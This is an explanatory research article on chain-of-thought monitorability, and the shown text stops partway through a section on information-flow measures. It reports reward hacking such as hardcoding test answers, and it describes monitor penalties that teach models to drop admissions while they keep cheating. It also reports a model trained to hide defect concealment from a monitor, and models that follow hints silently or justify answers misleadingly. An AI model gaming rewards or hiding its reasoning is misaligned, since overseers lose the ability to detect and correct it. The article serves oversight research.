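# Separating baseline unfaithfulness from pressure-induced obfuscation in reasoning traces

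## What is a reasoning trace, and in what two ways can it fail a monitor?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or an action. Reasoning models are language models trained to write such traces at length. Since the text is mostly ordinary language, developers and safety researchers can search it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task, usually with an automated monitor. This only works if the incriminating part is in the trace, and it can be missing for two reasons. The model may leave out something that influenced its answer even though nothing in its training favoured hiding it. Or its training may have favoured traces that a monitor would not flag, which led the model to leave the incriminating part out.

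### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each new token depends on the question and all the tokens before it. Whatever the model writes early in a trace therefore becomes input to everything that follows, including the final answer. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the trace to working memory. In the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, a long enough chain of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text. The model therefore needs its trace on hard tasks. On easier tasks it tends to write out its reasoning even though it could reach the answer without doing so, and that tendency is a less dependable basis for monitoring.

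Developers instil this way of working through reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a common version of it. The model writes eight attempts at the same problem, each consisting of a trace and an answer. A reward function takes the question and the answer, but not the trace, and returns a number R for each attempt. Each attempt then receives an "advantage":

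A = R − (average R of the eight attempts)

Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it in an attempt with a negative one. If two attempts out of eight receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the average is 0.25, so the two successes have an advantage of +0.75 and the six failures −0.25. The same advantage applies to the tokens of the trace and the tokens of the answer, even though the reward is computed without the trace. This kind of training therefore selects traces for the answers they lead to rather than for their accuracy.

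No reward depends on how the trace looks, so it may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues see this as an opportunity for monitoring. Models that exploit flaws in their tasks often write openly that they are doing so, in phrases like "Let's hack".

Reward hacking is when a model exploits such flaws in the scoring to earn reward without doing the task. Programming tasks are prone to it because a handful of tests stands in for the real requirement that the program be correct. Yan and Hewitt deliberately built an extreme case. Their true reward went to programs that passed all ten tests for a problem, and their faulty reward went to programs that passed at least one test and failed at least one.

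A monitor is a model or program that reads traces, actions or internal activations (the numbers a model computes between input and output) and flags suspected misbehaviour. In Yan and Hewitt's set-up, the monitor is a second language model that receives the problem, a sentence stating the task's purpose, and the trace. It returns 1 if the first model seems, from the trace, to be pursuing some other aim, and 0 if not. Developers can block a flagged response, replace it with a safer one or pass it to a person for review. A monitor errs when it flags harmless work or lets misbehaviour through. The second error, called a miss, is the concern here.

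### Faithfulness and monitorability

A trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a single step of a trace: the model's activations must encode the step's content, and this encoding must help cause the output. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can check faithfulness directly for a whole trace, because nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as reasoning. Researchers therefore rely on evidence from the model's behaviour.

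Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a given property of the model's behaviour from the trace, so it always depends on the monitor. Li and colleagues require the monitor to beat a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common verdict, on cases set aside for the test. Monitorability also depends on the text the monitor receives. Some providers release only a summary of the trace, which can omit the hesitations and changes of course that a monitor would need.

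*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses different tests for faithfulness and monitorability. To test faithfulness, the experimenters give a predictor the model's trace and answer for one question and ask it to predict the model's answer to a similar, altered question. The score is how much more accurate this predictor is than one without the trace. To test monitorability, they use an intervention that changes the model's answer, and a monitor that reads only the trace has to detect the influence.

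A trace can be faithful and still useless to a monitor. Suppose a model works through a chemistry problem and accurately writes down every step it uses, but in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. A human reader would learn nothing from it. Emmons and colleagues therefore grade legibility (whether a person can follow the text) separately from coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). An encoded trace can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage.

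A monitor can also misjudge a trace written in plain English. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-14B, an openly available reasoning model, examine code for security flaws. When they suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is modest evidence that the stated step has some effect on the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses, given the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer. The jury matched the human grade 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Because the jury had the information and misjudged it, its failures are little evidence about whether the traces were faithful.

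In the reverse case, a trace gives a false account of the answer but still alerts a monitor. On an exam question, DeepSeek-14B correctly answered that a speech by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem illustrated pilgrimage. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong option about trade routes, the model switched to that option. A trace could mention the professor in passing and then give a historical argument for trade routes as the reason, even if the endorsement was the only cause of the switch. The mention of the professor would still be enough for a monitor to suspect that the answer was swayed.

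The experiment did not establish whether its real traces were faithful or false in that way. The monitor that Li and colleagues used sorted 22 swayed and unswayed answers without a mistake, but a rule that looked only at the final answer would have done the same. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for the effect inside the model failed.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, call monitorability "weaker than" complete faithfulness, meaning that a trace may omit causes or rationalise and still help a monitor. That is true, but the encoded chemistry trace shows that a trace can also be faithful without being monitorable, so evidence for one is not enough to establish the other.

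### One hardcoded answer, two histories

For example, a model might be asked to write a function that returns the nth prime number, and the only test it can see checks that the input 10 gives 29. The model could hardcode the answer by submitting a function that returns 29 for every input. Its trace might read, in full: "The function has to return the nth prime. I can test each number for divisors and count the primes. The tenth prime is 29, which agrees with the test." A monitor that reads only the trace would find a sensible plan and flag nothing.

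In the first history, no monitor played a part in the model's training. The model learned to hardcode because hardcoding earned reward, and it never developed a habit of mentioning the hardcoding. Zhou and Tao (2026) observed similar hardcoding in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, where they trained a small model on programming problems that each had one visible test and further hidden tests. In the run without a monitor, 98% of the final attempts passed the visible test and failed a hidden one. Human reviewers classed 82% of the exploits they examined from that run as hardcoding. Yan and Hewitt observed a similar silence in traces that mostly kept discussing the task as stated while the answers broke its terms. No monitor contributed to their rewards, and the monitor they applied afterwards flagged only 18% of the hacking attempts on average.

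In the second history, the model used to write something like "the test only checks one value, so I'll just return 29". A monitor flagged these admissions during training, and each flag reduced the model's reward. The model stopped writing the admissions but kept hardcoding answers.

The advantage formula shows how that can happen. Suppose four attempts at the prime task all hardcode the answer, and two of them admit it in the trace. With no monitor, all four earn 1, so every advantage is zero and training neither encourages nor discourages admissions. With a penalty of 1 for each flagged trace, the two attempts with admissions earn 0, the two silent ones still earn 1, and the average is 0.5. Admissions then get an advantage of −0.5 and silence gets +0.5, while the effects on hardcoding itself cancel out. A genuine solution in the same group would also earn 1, so a penalty can move a model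 towards honest work as well, but this reward gives a genuine solution and a silent hack the same score.

Both histories may end in identical traces. In the first model, the missing admission is baseline unfaithfulness, meaning that the trace omits or misreports an influence and no pressure from a monitor shaped it. In the second, it is pressure-induced obfuscation, which is the loss of incriminating content that monitor pressure causes beyond what the same training would have produced without it. Only the additional loss counts, because the second model might have omitted some of its hacks anyway. Measuring that loss requires a comparison with a version of the model trained without the pressure, so reading one trace closely isn't enough. The distinction matters in practice because developers of the second model can drop the penalty from their next training run and hope that the admissions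 return, while the first model was already trained without a penalty.

### How monitor pressure arises

Monitor pressure is any influence in training that favours traces a monitor will not flag. In the simplest form, used in the example, a monitor scores each trace for suspiciousness and the training program subtracts that score from the reward. Developers can have much the same effect without a monitor in mind, for instance by penalising offensive or alarming language in traces. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) asks its industry to prefer, all else equal, not to train traces to "look nice". The Forum also declines to recommend that companies publish their models' traces, because an audience would give them a motive to tidy the text. A reward for brevity is not monitor pressure, because it does not favour unflagged traces as such. It may remove useful reasoning along with padding,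 but this counts as ordinary training drift.

Pressure can also affect the trace when rewards apply only to the output. The same network produces both, so training a model to keep bad-looking content out of its answers may teach it to do the same in its traces. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hadida and colleagues in which obfuscation learned from output rewards carried over to tasks the model had not trained on. Korbak and colleagues describe two less direct ways this can happen. People who rate answers may also see the traces and let them influence the ratings, which are later used to train a reward model. Developers may also use a monitor to find and repair exploitable training tasks, so that after many rounds the remaining hacks are the ones the monitor misses.

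The last route requires no reward. Haskins and colleagues (2026), whose recipe Anwar and colleagues reproduced, first trained an OpenAI open-weight model on synthetic documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. They then trained it on documents saying that a monitor read its reasoning and that it risked being shut down if the monitor detected concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, but the model kept denying defects and its intent became harder to read from its traces. In the reproduction, a monitor caught 39.5% of the false denials. That figure doesn't measure the effect of the documents about monitoring, since some of the misses might have occurred without them.

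### Where the question comes from

The experiments behind these ideas began in 2023. Turpin and colleagues planted biasing features in prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that these shifted models' answers without appearing in the traces (recounted in Young's *Lie to Me*, 2026). That year, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes, and found that how much the final answer depended on the trace varied considerably by task. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When a hint influenced the answer, both models failed to mention it more often than not. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reported unfaithful traces on ordinary questions with no hints planted. Also in 2025, Baker and colleagues argued for judging traces by monitorability instead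 of faithfulness. They had included a trace monitor in the reward, and according to Zhou and Tao's summary, the penalty could suppress visible evidence of misbehaviour faster than the misbehaviour itself.

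## How often do models leave out what influenced them when no monitor is involved?

Nobody can directly check a whole trace for faithfulness, so researchers measure omissions with hint tests, in which they deliberately add something to influence the model and check whether the trace mentions it as an influence.

### The hint test step by step

In *Lie to Me*, Young asks a model a multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. Young keeps only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. Another language model then reads the trace and judges whether the hint was a reason for the answer. Mentioning the hint isn't enough if the trace then reaches the answer independently.

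The result is a fraction:

acknowledgement rate = hint-changed answers whose trace admits the hint's influence ÷ all hint-changed answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with and without a hint. The hint moves 30 answers to the hinted option, 5 others change to a different option, and 65 stay the same. If 21 of the 30 traces mention the hint's influence and the other nine omit it, the acknowledgement rate is 21/30, or 70%.

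The rate does not depend on how often the model follows hints. A second model might follow only ten hints in a hundred questions and admit four. Its rate of 40% is worse, but it silently changes only six answers. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot therefore treats how susceptible a model is to cues and how much it conceals them as separate quantities. Someone choosing a model to deploy would want to know both.

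Some answers also change by chance. With four options, a model that switches at random will pick the hinted one a third of the time, and its trace will leave nothing out because the hint had no influence. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training method for more faithful reasoning, reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a chance match is unlikely. It also uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so that a switch to the wrong answer is easier to attribute to the hint.

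Standard hint tests include no statement that a monitor will read the model's trace and no instruction to hide the hint. They can't rule out monitor pressure earlier in the model's training, however, and few developers publish their whole training procedure. Hint-test rates for released models are therefore only an approximate measure of baseline unfaithfulness, but they are the closest one available.

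### Twelve models and six hints

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 498 questions, 300 from MMLU, which has exam questions across 57 subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint moved the target option to first place. It added no text that a trace could mention, so Young left it out of the main rates. The other five hints changed 10,276 answers, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the model acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those cases (69.7%).

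The average combines models with very different rates. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 39.7% of the hints it followed, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9%. Size explains little of this difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but they acknowledged 56.3% and 81.0%. Young suggests that training methods matter more. That may be right, but the 12 models also differ in data and architecture, so comparing them can't show which factor is responsible.

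The kind of hint mattered almost as much as the model:

| Hint | What the model was told | Hint-changed answers | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose the target option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes the target option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question list the target option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
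| Grader hacking | The automated grader expects the target option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed the target option | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged social pressure least often and rule-breaking most often, although Young had expected the lowest rates for the subtler hints. This may be because safety training encourages models to comment on ethical violations. The wording of the hints could also explain the difference. The consistency hint included a reminder that "you should reason independently", which could lead a model to present its answer as its own work. The unethical hint told the model to use the leaked information, and a model is likely to mention an instruction it is following. The experiment did not vary the wording within each kind of hint, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

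The mix of hints also affects how the models rank. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale changed its answers mostly in response to the grader and unethical hints, which it nearly always acknowledged. When Young weighted the five hints equally, its acknowledgment rate fell from 89.9% to 74.6%, while Seed-1.6-Flash's hardly changed. For some pairs of models, the order depends entirely on the hint. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 24.2% of the professor hints it followed and 96.4% of the grader hints, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think acknowledged 78.4% and 74.0%.

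*Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that training may teach models to leave out a hint even when nobody has asked them to, but puts more weight on a simpler explanation. Sentences in a trace generally help the model reach an answer, and a sentence admitting the hint's influence may not. A model that leans towards the option a professor suggested still has to work through the history or the chemistry, and writing "I am leaning this way because of the professor" doesn't help with that. On this account, the reasoning in the trace is often more than an excuse made up afterwards, though the hint biases it without being mentioned.

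### The 2025 figures and newer models

Young took the six kinds of hint from the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which reported acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both figures are now mainly of historical interest. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but used more explicit hints, a different judge and probably a later version of the model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also failed to reproduce the 39% in its post *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, and found that much of the difference might come from the choice of judge.

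Anthropic had by then stopped relying on hint tests. Its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, stated that recent Claude models hardly used the hints any more, which left little to measure. The Redwood experiment tested this claim on 30 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. All of them still followed incorrect hints some of the time. The newer Claude models did so less often than those from 2025, and the rate depended heavily on the hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never gave in to a user's wrong opinion but often followed grading code that appeared to have leaked into the prompt.

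In *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, open-weight models acknowledged hints most often. GPT-5 was fairly open about the hints it followed, but the later GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged them and followed incorrect hints more than most models did. This decline may not reflect a change in the reasoning traces themselves, because OpenAI releases only summaries of them and could have changed how it writes those summaries. Google also releases only summaries, as does Anthropic for its newest models.

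All 30 models also acknowledged hints more often when the hint led them to a wrong answer than when it led them to the right one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes solve a question on a second attempt without using the hint, so there is no influence to report. After the experimenters removed every question that a model ever got right unaided, the gap was still 19 points. The results for correct hints are based on few questions, often only a few dozen per model. An automated research system ran the experiments, and the human author put the chance that all the basic conclusions are accurate at around 85%.

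### The trace and the answer

Young also searched the traces and the answers separately for keywords such as "professor" or "unauthorized". Averaged over the 12 models, about 87.5% of the traces contained a keyword for the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. The figure for traces is higher than the judge's 69.7% because the keyword search counts hints that the model mentions and rejects, and because some keywords, such as "source", can appear for unrelated reasons.

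A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), sorted 10,506 hint-following cases by where the keywords appeared. They were only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A monitor that reads only answers would therefore miss most of the available evidence, while one that reads only traces would miss almost none. Even a monitor that reads both would find no mention of the hint in roughly one case in eight.

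Much of the difference between the traces and the answers comes from the set-up, although Young describes it as suppression. The system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes the user's message) required every model to give its final answer as a single letter. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, had hint keywords in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers, which usually consisted of the letter alone and so had no room for an acknowledgement. The figure of 28.6% would probably be different on a task that required an explanation.

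The answers that did contain explanations were sometimes misleading. Young read more than 60 cases by hand. In one, about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 noted in its trace that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. Its answer then defended the hinted option D by arguing that diabetics produce more dilute urine, with fewer of the minerals that encrust a catheter. That argument had not appeared in the trace, but a monitor reading only the answer would see it as independent medical reasoning.

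### From exam questions to agentic work

Monitors are mostly of interest for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a file system or an email account. A hint test resembles agentic misbehaviour in that something changes what the model does and the trace may not mention it. But following a hint takes no planning and is often innocent, since a professor's opinion, for example, is reasonable evidence about an exam question.

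The lack of planning seems to matter a lot. Emmons and colleagues had found that Google's Gemini models produced unfaithful traces mostly on easy tasks. Dhoot repeated the comparison with 11 models from six families. The models silently followed simple hints well above the baseline rate, but they followed hints that took a computation to work out only about as often as chance would predict. This is reassuring about elaborate sabotage, which an agent would have to plan. It is less reassuring about the hardcoded prime function in the earlier example, because returning 29 for every input takes about as little thought as copying a hinted letter.

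*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on more than exam questions. The models also made everyday choices, rated essays and job applications, and wrote code. The prompts contained an irrelevant detail, with no instruction to act on it or hide it. When a passing remark changed an everyday choice, such as which airline to book, the monitor detected its influence in only 16% of cases, even though it had been told which detail to look for. On a summary score of monitorability, where higher is better, the coding tasks reached 0.81, compared with 0.16 for everyday choices. In the coding tasks, the models had to pick a software library and write a program with it, which is closer to an agent's work than answering an exam question.

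In another version of the everyday choices, Duzan and Stickland broke the detail into a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. For example, the model had to piece together who contracted with whom to learn that an airline was connected to a company with a record of withholding wages. For the details that could take this form, having to reason about the influence raised the monitor's detection rate from 12% to 51%.

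Hint tests usually put the cue in the user's message, but agents also take in much of their information through tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. The study asked 15 open-weight models about contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included evidence of which side the user would favour. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, as if the model had just looked it up. The study then measured how often the traces behind answers that took the user's side stated the decision to do so. All 15 models stated it less often when the evidence came from a tool, with the difference ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo-3.1-32B. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning had only small effects on how much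 more they sided with the user without saying so when the evidence came from a tool, and the direction of these effects varied by model.

The size of that difference is somewhat uncertain. Every question had two sides, so a model that ignored the evidence and took a stance could still agree with the user up to half the time, and it would have no tailoring to disclose in its trace. Between 43% and 58% of answers agreed with the user, depending on the condition, and the figure was lowest when the evidence was raw material from a tool, such as an email thread. Gema and colleagues guarded against this by using only questions on which the model was non-committal without the evidence, but that doesn't establish which side it would have chosen if it had taken one. Models may have mentioned tool outputs less often partly because those outputs influenced them less. The researchers also wrote the tool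 call themselves, so the models were continuing a short script rather than working through a long task of their own.

### Why a borrowed baseline cannot serve as a control

These results make it risky to judge the effect of monitor pressure against a rate measured on a different model or set of hints. Suppose a developer trains GPT-OSS-120B further with a trace monitor in the reward, and the training has no effect on what the model admits. A test with the professor hint would then give the same 45.6% that Young found. This would look like a 39-point drop caused by monitor pressure if the developer compared it with the model's published overall rate of 84.9%, and like a 21-point gain if they compared it with Qwen3.5-27B's 24.2% on the same hint.

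Comparing rates across tasks can lead to the same mistake. In Yan and Hewitt's programming experiment, where the reward did not involve a monitor, a monitor flagged 18% of the hacks. Anyone who expected a rate near Young's average of 69.7% might have suspected obfuscation, when only the task and the way of counting differed.

Even the system prompt can shift the baseline. Duzan and Stickland added instructions that a developer might use to keep a model on topic, such as telling it to concentrate on price, timing and convenience. These instructions did not mention a monitor or ask the model to hide anything. The irrelevant details still influenced the everyday choices, but the monitor's detection rate fell from 16% to as little as 5%. A developer who tests a model without such a prompt before monitor training, and with one afterwards, could mistake the effect of the prompt for obfuscation.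 The comparison with a copy trained without the monitor therefore has to use the same hints, system prompt and judge for both models, and the same type of output, either traces or answers.

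## How much of that omission is produced by the way it is measured?

A judge can be wrong even when the same one is used for both models. The acknowledgement rate depends both on what the model wrote and on the rule for deciding whether a trace admits the hint's influence. Changing that rule can move the rate by tens of percentage points on the same traces.

### Three classifiers, one set of traces

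Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 hint-changed answers. The simplest searched each trace for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". A longer pipeline began with the same search and passed any trace without a match to three language models, which decided by majority vote. Claude Sonnet 4, the judge behind the 69.7% average, read every trace. The keyword search alone gave an acknowledgement rate of 74.4% and the pipeline 82.6%, so the overall spread was 12.9 points. For some hints the gap was much wider:

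| Hint | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethical information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader hacking | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

Cohen's kappa measures how much two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

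A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On the sycophancy hints, the pipeline and Sonnet gave the same verdict in 1,149 of 2,034 cases, or 56.5%. But the pipeline accepted about 97% of the traces and Sonnet about 54%, so they would have agreed 53.7% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

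In the sycophancy disagreements, only the pipeline found an acknowledgement in 883 cases, and only Sonnet did in two. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, but Sonnet required more than a mention. In Young's example, a trace notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and reports also arriving at B. Only the pipeline counts this as an acknowledgement.

Young considers both readings defensible, and the better one depends on the purpose. The model in this example gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. Sonnet's verdict is therefore the better measure of faithfulness. For a monitor, which only needs a clue, the pipeline's 97.3% is more accurate.

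Neither classifier has a known error rate, because Young had no human labels to check them against. Sonnet could be too generous as well as too strict. For example, it counted a vague reference to the "expected format" as an acknowledgement of the metadata hint. The pipeline's three models received only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, so they would have missed any admission after that point. The keyword-only figures are also inconsistent, because Young's keyword rates for the five hints average about 82% when weighted by the number of cases, not 74.4%.

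The choice of classifier also affects which model looks most open. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* had described the rankings as stable. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 0.90.

Language models judge some questions about a trace better than others. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, a model judge and a human rater decided whether each of 300 responses supported "yes" or "no", and their kappa was 0.994. Kappa was lower for identifying the kind of unfaithfulness in a trace, at only about 0.50 for flipped answers, 0.38 for manipulated facts and 0.21 for switched arguments. Deciding whether a professor's opinion was a reason for an answer is more like these harder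 judgements.

### Answers that would have changed anyway

Even a perfect judge would assess some of the wrong cases, because an answer can change between runs without the hint causing it. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and so could not measure how often the answer would have changed on a second unhinted run. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) draws its answers with some randomness, so it treats a switch to the hinted option as an observed change, not as proof that the hint caused it.

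A second unhinted run can be used to correct for switches that would happen by chance. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions twice without a hint, and 60 answers differ. If the changes fall evenly on the three other options, about 20 land on the option the hint favours. With the hint, 120 answers switch to that option, and 60 of their traces mention its influence. The raw acknowledgement rate is 60/120, or 50%. Removing the 20 expected chance switches from the denominator gives 60/100, or 60%.

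The correction matters more for models that rarely follow hints. Suppose further training makes the same model less likely to follow the hint, so that the hint now causes only 20 switches, and the model acknowledges the hint in 12 of them. The corrected rate is still 60%, but another 20 switches happen by chance, so the raw rate is 12/40, or 30%. The raw rate has fallen by 20 points even though the model acknowledges the same share of the hints it follows. If the training included a monitor, this drop could easily be mistaken for obfuscation.

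### Silent traces that still shape the answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. A trace has to compress a computation spread across the network into a sequence of sentences, so it will leave things out. In their view, a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete, but what it does include may still reflect the model's reasoning.

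The experimenters first reproduced the familiar result on three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, none of them trained as a reasoning model. The hints were a professor's opinion, metadata tags and black squares marking an option. For every model, hint and question set, roughly 80% or more of the answers changed by the hint came with traces that did not acknowledge it. In two larger models, one of them a reasoning model, the figure was as low as 65%. The experimenters then applied other tests to the traces that did not acknowledge the hint.

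The filler-token test replaces the whole trace with three dots and has the model answer again. If the answer changes, the trace was contributing to the original answer. Results varied greatly between question sets. With the professor hint, Gemma's answer changed for 531 of 1,181 silent traces on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but for none of 83 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts.

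The unlearning test changes the model instead of the text. The experimenters adjust the model's parameters to make it less likely to produce one step of the trace, then have it answer without any trace. If the answer changes, they count the step as one the model relied on, and a trace passes if it has at least one such step. The test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without its trace, so it mostly covers traces that fail the filler-token test. With the professor hint, 32 of 34 usable traces from the smaller Llama model passed on OpenbookQA, another set of science questions. None of Gemma's 83 passed on StrategyQA.

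The one-step rule makes the unlearning test rather easy to pass. The procedure for choosing the test's settings allowed up to 5% of the answers to other questions to change. If each step had an independent 5% chance of such a side effect, a ten-step trace would pass by accident about 40% of the time.

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a hint into a part that reaches the answer through the trace and a part that bypasses it. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the trace written without the hint and c_h the trace written with it. The probability that the model gives to the hinted option is p. Averaged over questions:

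direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The experimenters measure the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the original trace. They measure the indirect effect by removing the hint and supplying the trace that the model wrote when it had the hint. Suppose the hinted option starts with a probability of 10%. If adding the hint alone raises it to 30%, and supplying the new trace alone raises it to 45%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 35.

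For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models on all three question sets, even though the traces did not acknowledge the hint. Metadata tags, which give the answer outright, acted mostly through the direct path, while the black squares acted mostly through the trace. But for Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning model, traces written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

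Some of the traces show how a hint can influence the answer without being mentioned. In one, the model took "electrical path" to mean a physical path that has to be kept clear, which suited the hinted answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how to locate such shifts by restarting the model from different points in a trace and comparing the answers that follow. However, a positive indirect effect doesn't require real reasoning, because a trace that only states the hinted option near its end could also make the model choose it, even if the argument before it was a rationalization.

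These results weaken the claim that traces that don't mention a hint have no effect on the answer. They are less useful for monitoring, because a trace can pass on a hint's influence to the answer without showing a reader where that influence came from. A trace that is only incomplete still counts as baseline unfaithfulness. If it omits a plan to hardcode a test, knowing that the remaining sentences affected the output does little to help a monitor.

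### What one mention in 16 traces is worth

To separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness, Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models more attempts. They generated 128 traces per question and kept the n traces whose answers switched to the hinted option. If c of those acknowledge the hint, the chance that a random draw of k traces includes at least one acknowledgement is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

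C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n, so the fraction is the chance that every trace in the draw is silent. The experimenters averaged the result over questions, leaving out those with fewer than 32 switched answers.

With the professor hint, Gemma's score reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With metadata tags and black squares, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three. The experimenters interpret Gemma's steep rise as evidence that the professor hint shapes the reasoning in every run, but that the model only sometimes writes it down. They argue that if a model were faithful at random, its scores would rise similarly for all the hints.

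The numbers don't support that inference. Drawing more traces can only raise the score or leave it level, and how fast it rises depends on how common acknowledgements are in single traces. In the main test, with one trace per question, Gemma acknowledged the professor hint in 17% to 20% of cases, depending on the questions. If every trace had an independent 18% chance of an acknowledgement, 16 traces would include at least one about 96% of the time. For metadata tags, the single-trace rate was below 1%. At 0.5%, 16 traces would include an acknowledgement only about 8% of the time, which would look almost flat on a graph. Random variation between traces would therefore produce both curves, given the different single-trace rates.

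The judge, a small OpenAI model, may also have inflated the professor curve. The experimenters checked it against 100 traces they had labelled by hand. It agreed with their labels on 80 traces, whereas always answering "not acknowledged" would have agreed on 84. Its reported precision of 36% and recall of 31% imply that it found only five of the 16 real acknowledgements and wrongly credited nine of the 84 silent traces with one.

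Zaman and Srivastava were mainly worried about acknowledgements the judge missed. They repeated the filler-token and unlearning tests on traces without any hint words, and the overall pattern held. But that check doesn't cover faithful@k, where a question counts as faithful if the judge wrongly credits just one of 16 traces. If the judge wrongly credited 9 in 84 silent traces, and its errors were independent, about 84% of questions would pass at k = 16 even if no trace admitted anything. Real errors tend to repeat on similar traces, and they must be rarer for metadata tags and black squares, since the curves for those hints stayed low. Even so, the score of 0.9 is not a reliable estimate of the share of questions on which Gemma acknowledged the professor at least once.

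A monitor normally has only the trace the model wrote before it acted. When Gemma was given the professor hint, that trace omitted the hint in about four cases out of five, and 15 other traces the model might have written don't change that. Resampling could help in an audit, where investigators have time to rerun the task and read every attempt. They would need a monitor with few false alarms, because false alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts.

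### Measures that do not need a hint

Hint tests only measure influences that an experimenter thought to plant. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose measures that apply to any task. The paper treats a response as a prompt P, a trace C and an answer A. In a faithful response, the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt through the trace, with no shortcut from prompt to answer. The paper sets three requirements for faithfulness.

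Sufficiency means that the trace leaves little doubt about the answer:

H(A | C) is low

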